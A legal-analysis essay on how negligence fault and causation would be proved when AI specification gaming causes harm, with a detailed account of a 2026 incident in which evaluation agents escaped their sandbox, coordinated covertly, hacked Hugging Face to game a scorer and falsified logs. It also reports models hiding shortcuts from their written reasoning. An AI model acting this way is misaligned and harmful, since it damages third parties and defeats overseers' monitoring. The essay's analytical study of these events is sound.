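# Liability for harm from untested specification gaming: how fault and causation would be established for AI systems

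## Specification gaming and the parts of a liability claim

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that meets the literal terms of its goal without producing the result its makers wanted. The standard definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The specification is the goal in the form the system receives it: a reward signal during training, a script that grades its answers, a business metric or a written instruction. When the specification is a training reward or a score, engineers usually call the behaviour reward hacking.

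If specification gaming injures someone, that person has to claim under the general rules on who pays for accidents. The claim depends heavily on what the developer (the organisation that trained the model) knew, checked and could have checked. The hardest cases are those in which the developer ran no test that covered the behaviour, because there is no test record to show what it knew or might have learned.

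### How a system comes to game its specification

The outcome that an AI system's makers want is often hard to measure, so they choose a proxy that a computer can score and train the system to raise that score. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the system tries actions, software scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. Because the procedure uses only the score, it reinforces a high-scoring action whether or not the action achieves the intended outcome.

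In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, on a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Nobody was hurt, and the assumption was a natural one to make about a game. A claimant's lawyer would challenge the same kind of assumption if a developer made it about a system that handles medical records.

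Designers often build assumptions into a specification without knowing it. Krakovna and colleagues describe these as "details that simply never occurred to the designer". They also point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly wrong specification, where a weaker algorithm would have done roughly what the designer wanted. A specification that caused no trouble with an older model can therefore fail with a stronger one, so a clean test of the old model is poor evidence about the new one. Replacing a written formula with human ratings does not remove the problem, because a system can learn to produce what looks right to the rater.

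*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) puts the idea in mathematical form. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the true reward that the policy earns on average, and P(π) is the average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that P(π′) > P(π) while J(π′) < J(π). In the boat race, π finishes the course and π′ circles the lagoon. The paper proves that if every possible policy is open to the system, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe from hacking only when the proxy or the true reward is constant. Real systems explore only some policies, so the theorem shows that gaming is possible but not how likely it is. Still, it suggests that a claimant will gain little by arguing that the developer should have written a flawless goal. The claimant would do better to argue that the developer should have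 looked for the gap between the proxy and the true reward, or limited the damage it could do.

Specification gaming also occurs outside video games. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI described reward hacking as present in all current frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones. It added that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to separate gaming from wanted behavior during training. Whether a system gamed its specification depends on what its makers intended, so someone will have to prove that intention in court from documents and testimony.

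### Telling it apart from other failures

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to work through a queue of laboratory results. The developer wants the agent to read each result and alert a doctor to anything abnormal, but in training rewards it for the number of results it closes. At the hospital, the agent closes results without alerting anyone, and a patient's cancer goes untreated for a year. This is specification gaming, because the agent increased the count it was trained to increase without doing what the developer wanted.

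If a hospital manager, worried about published waiting times, had told the agent to bury the abnormal results, that would be misuse. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes the same distinction with two examples. In one, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the other, a criminal uses a model to write a destructive computer worm. Misuse involves a human wrongdoer, so a court has to decide whether that person's act relieves the developer of responsibility.

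An ordinary software bug makes a program depart from its design, as would happen if a programmer's mistake made the agent skip every result dated 29 February. In specification gaming, the learning algorithm works properly, and Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in how the task was specified. The two can overlap, because a system may raise its score by exploiting a bug in the software around it.

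A factual error is different again. The agent might read a result, mistake an abnormal value for a normal one and close the file as usual. This error may have nothing to do with the reward. But if the people who scored the agent in training rarely questioned a verdict of "normal", the agent could have learned to give that verdict because it was rewarded. The output alone would not show which explanation was correct.

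A system can also cause harm by faithfully pursuing a bad goal. If the developer and the hospital wanted an empty queue and did not care about alerts, the system did what they wanted, and the patient's complaint is about their choice of goal. Testing is mostly irrelevant in that case, because there was no hidden behaviour to discover.

### What the developer had tested

Even in cases of true specification gaming, the developer's position in court depends on what it did beforehand. If it never checked whether the agent would mark tasks complete without doing the work, the claim is about an omission, which negligence law covers. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), the instruction that California judges read to juries, provides that a person can be negligent by acting or by failing to act.

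The developer may instead have tested for gaming in a different setting. Suppose it checked whether the agent cheated on programming tasks, found little cheating, and never tested it on a queue of medical results. The developer could show that it had made a real effort, so the dispute would be over whether a reasonably careful developer would have seen that the hospital setting was different enough to need its own test.

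In both of these cases the behaviour was untested, meaning that no test the developer ran covered it. The case would be quite different if an engineer had noticed in the trial logs that the agent was closing files unread, and the company had released it anyway. The developer's knowledge would then be at issue. It would find it hard to claim that it did not foresee the danger, and the parties would dispute who read the logs, what they concluded from them and why the release went ahead.

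A claimant will often not know at the outset which of these cases it has. In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that a clear and egregious malfunction supports a strong inference that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have detected a highly significant risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The inference is persuasive when any sensible test would have revealed the behaviour. It is weaker when the gaming appears only in an unusual setting, because a developer could have tested carefully and seen nothing.

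A developer that looks for specification gaming creates documents that a claimant can later use to prove knowledge, which gives developers a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The size of this effect depends largely on how readily courts treat the failure to look as negligence in itself.

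### What the claimant has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, a tort being a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. It applies by default. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The hospital patient, who has probably never heard of the developer, can sue. Lawyers divide the claim into elements, and the usual list has five:

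1. Duty of care: the developer had a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the person harmed.
2. Breach: its conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care the law required in the circumstances.
3. Factual causation: the harm would have been avoided had the developer taken the care it omitted.
4. Scope of liability, also called proximate cause: the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless in the first place.
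5. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that negligence law compensates.

Courts group the parts of a negligence claim differently. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) lists three things for the jury to find: that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff (the American word for claimant) was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

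Whether a developer owes a duty of care depends on the kind of loss. A year of untreated cancer is bodily injury, which the general duty plainly covers. For purely financial or emotional harm, the duty exists only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a customer. Under present doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, however poor the testing was. An agent that games a sales target could easily cause this kind of financial loss.

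The claimant must prove every element by a preponderance of the evidence, which Shouse Law, a California law firm, explains as "more likely true than not". This standard is far lower than the criminal one and does not require a full account of what happened inside the model. The Justice Speakers Institute observes that negligence law already handles complex chains of cause and effect, such as chemical exposures and drug side effects, without requiring perfect explanations. The same rules allow a court to divide fault among a developer, a deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use) and a user.

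Ramakrishnan thinks that the victim of an egregious malfunction will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but that the expense and uncertainty of finding it lower the settlement the victim can expect and may deter a suit altogether. Because most viable tort claims end in settlement, the burden of proof has much of its effect before any trial.

Other legal routes require different proof. A product liability claim requires proof that the product was defective. Some American states judge this by tests stricter than negligence, and others by tests close to it. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. In regulatory enforcement, a public authority seeks penalties or orders under a statute, often without having to show that anyone was injured.

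### Where an untested behaviour strains the claim

The British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* says that the institute's project committee rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new body of law and disagreed that strict liability was the only solution. It also describes a school of thought that autonomous AI overturns the basic ideas of fault and causation, and that the developer or user of a system should therefore answer for whatever it does, at fault or not. The committee's position seems sounder for specification gaming, because every element on the list still has a meaning when the defendant is an AI developer, although three of them become harder to prove.

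Scope of liability is harder to establish because the developer will say that it could not have foreseen the behaviour. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that unforeseeability typically defeats a claim, and that judges sometimes use this pliable concept to avoid a result they find unfair. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated, not on whether the designer thought of the particular trick. A reasonable person might have anticipated the general tendency of trained systems to exploit a badly chosen score.

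On breach, the developer will argue that no accepted test existed. Courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Where the industry has no settled practice, the claimant lacks that evidence and has to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have devised its own test.

Factual causation is the third difficulty, because a test might have missed the behaviour. The hospital patient has to show that a reasonable test would probably have revealed the unread closures, and that the developer would then have done something that prevented the injury.

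These defences can conflict. A developer that argues that every model games its score and that nobody has a reliable test for it helps its case on breach but concedes a good deal on foreseeability. The patient has a similar problem in describing the risk. The broad risk that an agent trained on a count will raise the count without doing the work is easy to foresee. But a test for it could take many forms, and the patient would struggle to prove that the one a careful developer chose would have caught this agent closing these results. If the patient instead describes the risk as the agent closing abnormal blood tests unread when the queue is long, the right test is obvious, but it is much harder to argue that anyone should have thought of that risk beforehand. To win, the patient needs a description broad enough for the developer to have foreseen the risk and narrow enough for a test to have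 found it.

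## Proving that the system gamed its specification

A court has to know what went wrong before it can decide what the developer should have tested. If the hospital's agent closed the cancer patient's results because of a programming error, the missing precaution was ordinary software testing, and expert evidence about reward hacking would be irrelevant. The patient proves specification gaming as a fact, on the "more likely than not" standard, because it identifies the precaution the developer left out, though it is not itself an element of negligence in American law.

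To prove that the system gamed its specification, the patient has to state what the specification rewarded and what the developer intended, then show that the agent's behaviour met the specification but not the intention. The patient also has to connect the behaviour to the training or the score, and to rule out misuse, a bug and a factual error.

### From the reward to the behaviour

The best evidence of the specification is the code that computed the reward, together with its version history, since engineers often change a reward during development. If the code adds a point whenever a result's status changes to "closed" and never checks whether the agent opened the file or sent an alert, an expert can explain that to a jury in a few minutes. Proof is harder if human raters or a second AI model scored the agent's work, because no code then defines what earned a high score. The patient would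 need the raters' instructions or the grading model's prompt, and a large sample of the scores given.

Evidence of what the developer intended comes from design papers, the contract with the hospital, sales material, messages between engineers, and testimony. This intention is usually easy to prove, because no developer will testify that it wanted abnormal results buried. But if the developer advertised an agent that "clears routine results without human review", it could argue that it meant the agent to close some files quickly, and that the agent merely misjudged which ones. Documents written before the injury should carry more weight on this question than testimony prepared for trial.

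To compare the behaviour with the specification, the patient needs the action log, which records each file the agent opened, each command it ran and each message it sent. An expert can run the logged actions through the reward code to calculate the score they would have earned. If closing 400 results unread earns more than reading 50 and alerting a doctor to three of them, the scores show that the reward differed from the developer's purpose.

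Training records can help show why the agent acted as it did, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If early copies rarely closed results without reading them, later copies often did, and doing so earned higher rewards during training, then training is the likely cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. The framework dates from December 2026, so a developer would probably challenge expert testimony based on it under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert to use reliable methods and apply them reliably.

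The most direct evidence is a rerun, in which an expert gives the same version of the model the same queue of results and watches what it does. Because a model's output varies between attempts, the expert has to rerun it many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs. The expert can then change one condition at a time. If the agent stops closing files unread when its instructions no longer mention the number closed, mentioning that number probably caused the behaviour.

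Reruns also help to exclude the other explanations. The expert can check for a factual error by showing the agent the patient's blood results on their own and asking whether they are abnormal. If the agent recognises the abnormality there but still closes the same file unread in a long queue, it did not close the file because it misread the results. The expert can check for a bug by correcting the suspect code and running the queue again. To check for misuse, the expert relies mainly on records of the instructions that hospital staff gave the agent and of who could change them.

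Even so, it may still be hard to tell gaming from error. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reports that models that cheat more often on agent tasks also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions more often. The post suggests that a general tendency to make things up might explain both, but allows for other common causes. A patient who proves that the agent often made things up has therefore not ruled out reward hacking, but need not rule out every rival explanation to win.

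### Getting the evidence from the developer

The developer holds nearly all of this material. In American civil cases, a claimant obtains it through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and state courts have broadly similar rules. But discovery normally comes after the complaint, and a federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. The patient would therefore have to start with evidence from outside the developer: medical records, the hospital's own logs, published incident reports and research on similar models.

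The patient's lawyer would need to act quickly because companies delete logs on a schedule and retire old models. The duty to preserve evidence begins once a party should reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, so the lawyer would immediately send a preservation letter naming the logs, the reward code, the training records and the exact version of the model. A court can also order preservation. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order invaded its users' privacy, and a developer whose logs are full of medical records could make a stronger privacy objection.

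Under Rule 37(e), if electronic evidence is permanently lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, the court can order measures to cure the resulting disadvantage. The court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A developer that carelessly let its logs expire would therefore avoid that presumption, even though the patient might no longer be able to show what the agent did.

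Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample documents and electronic information, so the patient can argue for rerunning the system as well as copying files. Rule 30(b)(6) lets the patient require the company to designate a witness to testify about what the company knows, such as how it built the reward. The patient can use a Rule 45 subpoena to get evidence from outsiders, such as a cloud provider or an independent testing group.

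The developer will object that its reward code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are trade secrets. American law does not absolutely protect trade secrets from discovery, but Rule 26(c) allows a judge to limit who sees them and how. In software cases, judges commonly restrict source code to outside lawyers and experts, who read it on a computer with no internet connection. For reruns, a judge might have the developer carry out an experiment designed by both sides' experts. The patient would then depend on the developer's staff to run it honestly, so the order should let the patient's expert watch and keep the raw output. European courts will also be able to order disclosure under the EU's new product liability rules.

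Proportionality may be the harder objection when the claim is small, because a judge can refuse expensive reruns however relevant the results would be.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence alone

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A passage in which the hospital's agent wrote "closing these unread will raise the count" would look to a jury like a confession. The absence of such a passage proves much less, because a model can game its specification without writing about it, and training can make this omission more common.

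*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. A lawyer who searched the reasoning for admissions would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts taken at the end of the run.

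According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. The results show that a model's reasoning can look cleaner while its conduct gets worse, but they come from one small run that fed into no production model, so the percentages are not estimates for any product.

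*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes several accidents at Anthropic like Google's, and credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding them. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) A claimant should therefore ask in discovery whether any reward or penalty was ever applied to the model's reasoning. Even without such an accident, the reasoning may be uninformative. According to *why do models task game*, models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive, and typically write something like "Let me summarize what I've done."

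The case should rest mainly on logs, reward code and reruns, with the agent's written reasoning as supporting evidence. If the reasoning and the log conflict, the log is usually more reliable evidence of what the agent did, although the Hugging Face incident shows that an agent can alter a log too.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which has led to a lawsuit, left an unusually full record. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

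| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's research environment got around controls and reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and making disallowed internet connections. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through a shared internal server. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
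| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and tightened access. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. |
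| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face. |

OpenAI thus learned of its agents' role a week after the intrusion ended, from an alert about something else. The report concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board's significance in early July, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. A claimant would want to question both groups about what they told each other.

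The specification in this case consisted of written instructions and an automated scorer, which did not match. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that the instructions allowed only one intended route to each flag and warned that any other would fail. As they understand it, however, OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the task, and they could have passed by submitting them. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts as well, so they looked for ways to fool it.

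OpenAI's intent is easy to prove because the company wrote in its technical report that the evaluation was meant to measure whether a model could exploit the weakness itself, not obtain the answer another way. A claimant can generally use a company's own published statement as evidence against it.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI said the agents at Hugging Face were searching for test solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly sought information about how the scorer worked. An automated review of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30, though the investigators had little time to check these labels. The difference matters little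 to a claimant, because either way the agents were trying to pass without doing the task.

A stronger defence argument is that the intrusion may not have worked. METR did not see the agents find a general way past the scorer they imagined, and many of them stopped abruptly early on 12 July. Strictly, behaviour that earns no score does not meet the specification. That objection seems a weak answer to liability, because Hugging Face has to explain why the agents attacked it, and a failed attempt to cheat harms the victim as much as a successful one.

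The figures on unsolved tasks are the strongest evidence linking the agents' behavior to the score. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not earn the score in the intended way apparently looked for another way. Time could explain part of the gap, because agents stop working once they solve their task, and OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. But even then, the agents would still have been pursuing the score after the intended route had failed.

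Training supplies a second link. OpenAI's later review found that similar conduct had earned reward while the models were learning. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received a positive reward, and the training procedure reinforced this behavior. This general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and so did probing of systems outside the task. These findings are good evidence that training contributed. A comparison with a similar model that had never received those rewards would be better evidence, but neither investigation reports one.

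No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense, although OpenAI had set them hacking tasks and switched off safeguards. Some agents joined after another agent assigned them work, which complicates the account but does not add a human wrongdoer. Software flaws explain how the agents got out, and broken tasks explain why they could not succeed honestly, but neither explains why they went on to attack Hugging Face.

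A factual error would mean that the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise, but METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, it found strong evidence that agents often described their conduct as unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents held back, including one that declined to take part and another that avoided changes that might have disrupted Hugging Face's machines. But such concerns rarely altered what the agents did, and none of them alerted a human. The agents' written reasoning is useful here because it is consistent with the instructions, the message board and the actions on Hugging Face's systems.

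A defendant would still have grounds to attack METR's evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, to read them. OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited the number of verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Hugging Face's server records would be an important check because they come from outside the environment where the agents tampered with logs.

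The analysis also used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. Few individual claimants could afford a similar analysis, and a judge might hesitate to make a defendant pay for one.

Two pieces of evidence would be worth an early preservation request. One is the storage of the server that OpenAI took offline on 5 July. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement server started, and OpenAI told it that the switch had erased the earlier messages from the board. But OpenAI's technical report says that responders preserved the old server's storage, which may show what the agents were doing when staff let the June run continue. The other is the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. METR could not query it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to researchers. Those steps make sense for safety, but the model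 apparently still exists, so a court could order OpenAI to keep it and allow controlled reruns. OpenAI has run new experiments on other models since the incident, so it could hardly object that such experiments are impossible in principle.

OpenAI might also claim privilege over parts of its investigation. It says that outside lawyers and experts retained to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike, took part in the response. American law often protects material that a party prepares because it expects litigation, but not the underlying facts, so the logs would still be discoverable. An expert's report may not be protected either. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have obtained a similar report for business reasons anyway.

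## Who can be sued, and whether the AI's autonomy is a defence

The patient cannot sue the agent, because American law does not recognise an AI model as a legal person. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can be a defendant. A model has no money to pay damages and no capacity to answer a complaint.

This also rules out an argument that claimants often use against employers. An employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. That requires a wrong by an employee, and software cannot commit one in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. The paper traces the scholarly debate about legal personhood for AI to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum. Personhood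 would be of little use to the patient unless the law also required the agent to hold assets or carry insurance.

### Choosing among the companies

The hospital is the easiest defendant to sue, because it used the agent on its patients' results and already owes those patients a duty of care. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, expects a company that runs a tool built on someone else's model to be fully liable if the tool goes wrong. But the hospital may have a good defence on fault, because the seller described the agent as fit for the job and the hospital never saw the reward code. California also caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases against health care providers, and the cap does not generally protect software companies.

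The developer chose the reward and was best placed to test what the agent had learned from it. If one company trained a general model and another built the medical agent on top of it, the first will say it only supplied a component. American product law generally protects a component supplier if the component was sound and the supplier had no substantial part in designing the finished product. That argument is much weaker if the model learned to game scores while the first company was training it, since the component would then not be sound.

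A tool supplier, such as the company whose software let the agent close a result without opening it, is a plausible defendant only if that feature was carelessly designed or defective. The nurse who typed the instruction probably did nothing wrong, and if the nurse was careless, the hospital would be liable.

The patient should usually sue the hospital and the developer together, because a defendant sued alone will blame whoever was not sued. The patient also has to name the right company within a corporate group. The nonprofit that sued over the Hugging Face intrusion named both OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. In a separate case, the Florida Attorney General's Office also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging reckless and wilful conduct. A claim against an officer requires personal wrongdoing of that kind, and running the company is not enough.

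### When a developer owes a duty to strangers

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, as the California Legislature restated it when considering AB 316, makes a person responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. This duty is broad, so a developer that releases a dangerous agent needs a reason to be exempt from it.

Courts sometimes grant exemptions from the duty of care on policy grounds. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the considerations, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, the burden a duty would impose and whether insurance is available. The same court held in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who caught COVID-19 through the workplace. Her illness was foreseeable, but the court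 feared an unmanageable number of claims. A developer whose model serves hundreds of millions of people could make a similar argument. It seems unlikely to succeed for bodily injury, because car makers also sell to millions and owe a duty to pedestrians.

The duty is easier to dispute when a human wrongdoer directly harms the victim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of the man who stalked her. OpenAI can invoke the general rule that nobody has to control a third party's conduct, although the woman also says she had sent the company an abuse notice. Pure specification gaming involves no such third party, so the duty is easier to establish.

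Property damage normally falls under the general duty too. If a warehouse robot trained to maximise pallets moved per hour crushes another company's stock, that company can sue for the damage. Damage to computers is less straightforward. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers, because they neither damaged the machines nor impaired how they worked. An intruder that takes control of servers interferes with them more than unwanted emails do. But much of the cost of an intrusion is staff time and replacing passwords and keys, and a developer would argue that these are financial losses rather than property damage.

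By contrast, a claimant who suffers purely financial loss needs a special reason to be owed a duty. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the customers they had lost while residents were away. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. An exception covers claimants whom a transaction was meant to benefit. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder whose delays kept it closed, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. By analogy, a developer that builds an agent to manage the savings of a pension fund's members might owe those members a duty. It would probably owe none to a shop that loses trade because the agent's mistakes ruined its customers financially. The patient can claim lost wages along with the bodily injury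 that caused them.

### Contracts, Section 230 and free speech

Developers' terms of service commonly limit damages and send disputes to private arbitration. Kolochenko warns that suing an AI vendor rarely works because such disclaimers tend to hold. The hospital signed the contract, so it may be unable to recover from the developer what it pays the patient. The patient signed nothing with the developer, so the terms generally don't prevent the patient from suing it.

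Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have used it to defeat many claims. It does not cover content that the service helped to create, so its protection is doubtful for a chatbot's answers, which the model composes. It is even less likely to apply when an agent closes a medical file or logs in with a stolen password, because the claim is not about publishing.

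A free-speech defence is also hard to apply to actions. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The developer could argue for protection because the alleged harm came through words. That argument would be harder to make for an AI system that wrongly marked a blood test as reviewed, since doing so expresses no opinion to anyone.

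However, some agents act through words. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The free-speech rules that limit defamation claims would apply to that post, but Section 230 would be a poor fit because the agent wrote the post itself.

### What section 1714.46 bars

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The rule applies to developers, deployers and users, even when the AI's act surprised them. AB 316 added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

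Under the section, a defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The Senate added clarifications about defences and evidence on 2 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed.

In the hospital case, the developer could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent decided by itself to close the files. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the behaviour, that the cancer was already untreatable when the results arrived, or that the hospital had disabled the alerts. But the same evidence can support both a permitted argument and the forbidden one. If an engineer testifies that the agent's conduct astonished the whole team, that is evidence about foreseeability, but a jury may take it to mean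 that the AI is to blame instead of the company. A judge would probably have to explain the difference in the jury instructions.

The wording also suggests that a jury cannot assign a share of the fault to the AI system. The section refers to the fault of other persons and entities, and an AI system is neither in the usual legal sense. Without that limit, a developer barred from using the AI's autonomy as a defence could still use it to reduce its own share of the fault.

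The section creates no new duty, and the patient still has to prove carelessness and causation. LCW's *AB 316 Defendant in a Civil Lawsuit Cannot Shift Liability to AI*, a law firm's note for employers, reads the statute as establishing that the user of AI, and not the technology, may be liable. The word "may" matters because liability still depends on that proof. Kolochenko argues that "AI did it" was never an excuse in law. If that is right, the section does little more than stop defendants from comparing an agent's decision to the independent act of a human wrongdoer. Defendants in states without such a statute can still try that comparison.

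### The LASST lawsuit

The first prominent test of the section comes from the Hugging Face intrusion. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Hugging Face is not a party. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. California's attorney general sued separately in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

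LASST mainly alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under section 502, so LASST brought its case under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private claimants to challenge unlawful or unfair business practices.

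Private claimants can sue under that statute only if they have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. OpenAI will probably reply that LASST briefs people about dangerous AI anyway.

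The hardest element for LASST to prove is that OpenAI acted "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint attributes knowledge to the agents and also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The agents' written reasoning supports the first allegation as a description, since many of them noted that their conduct was outside the task. But a company normally knows things through its human staff, and no settled rule attributes a model's reasoning to its developer. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not treat what the agents "knew" as OpenAI's knowledge.

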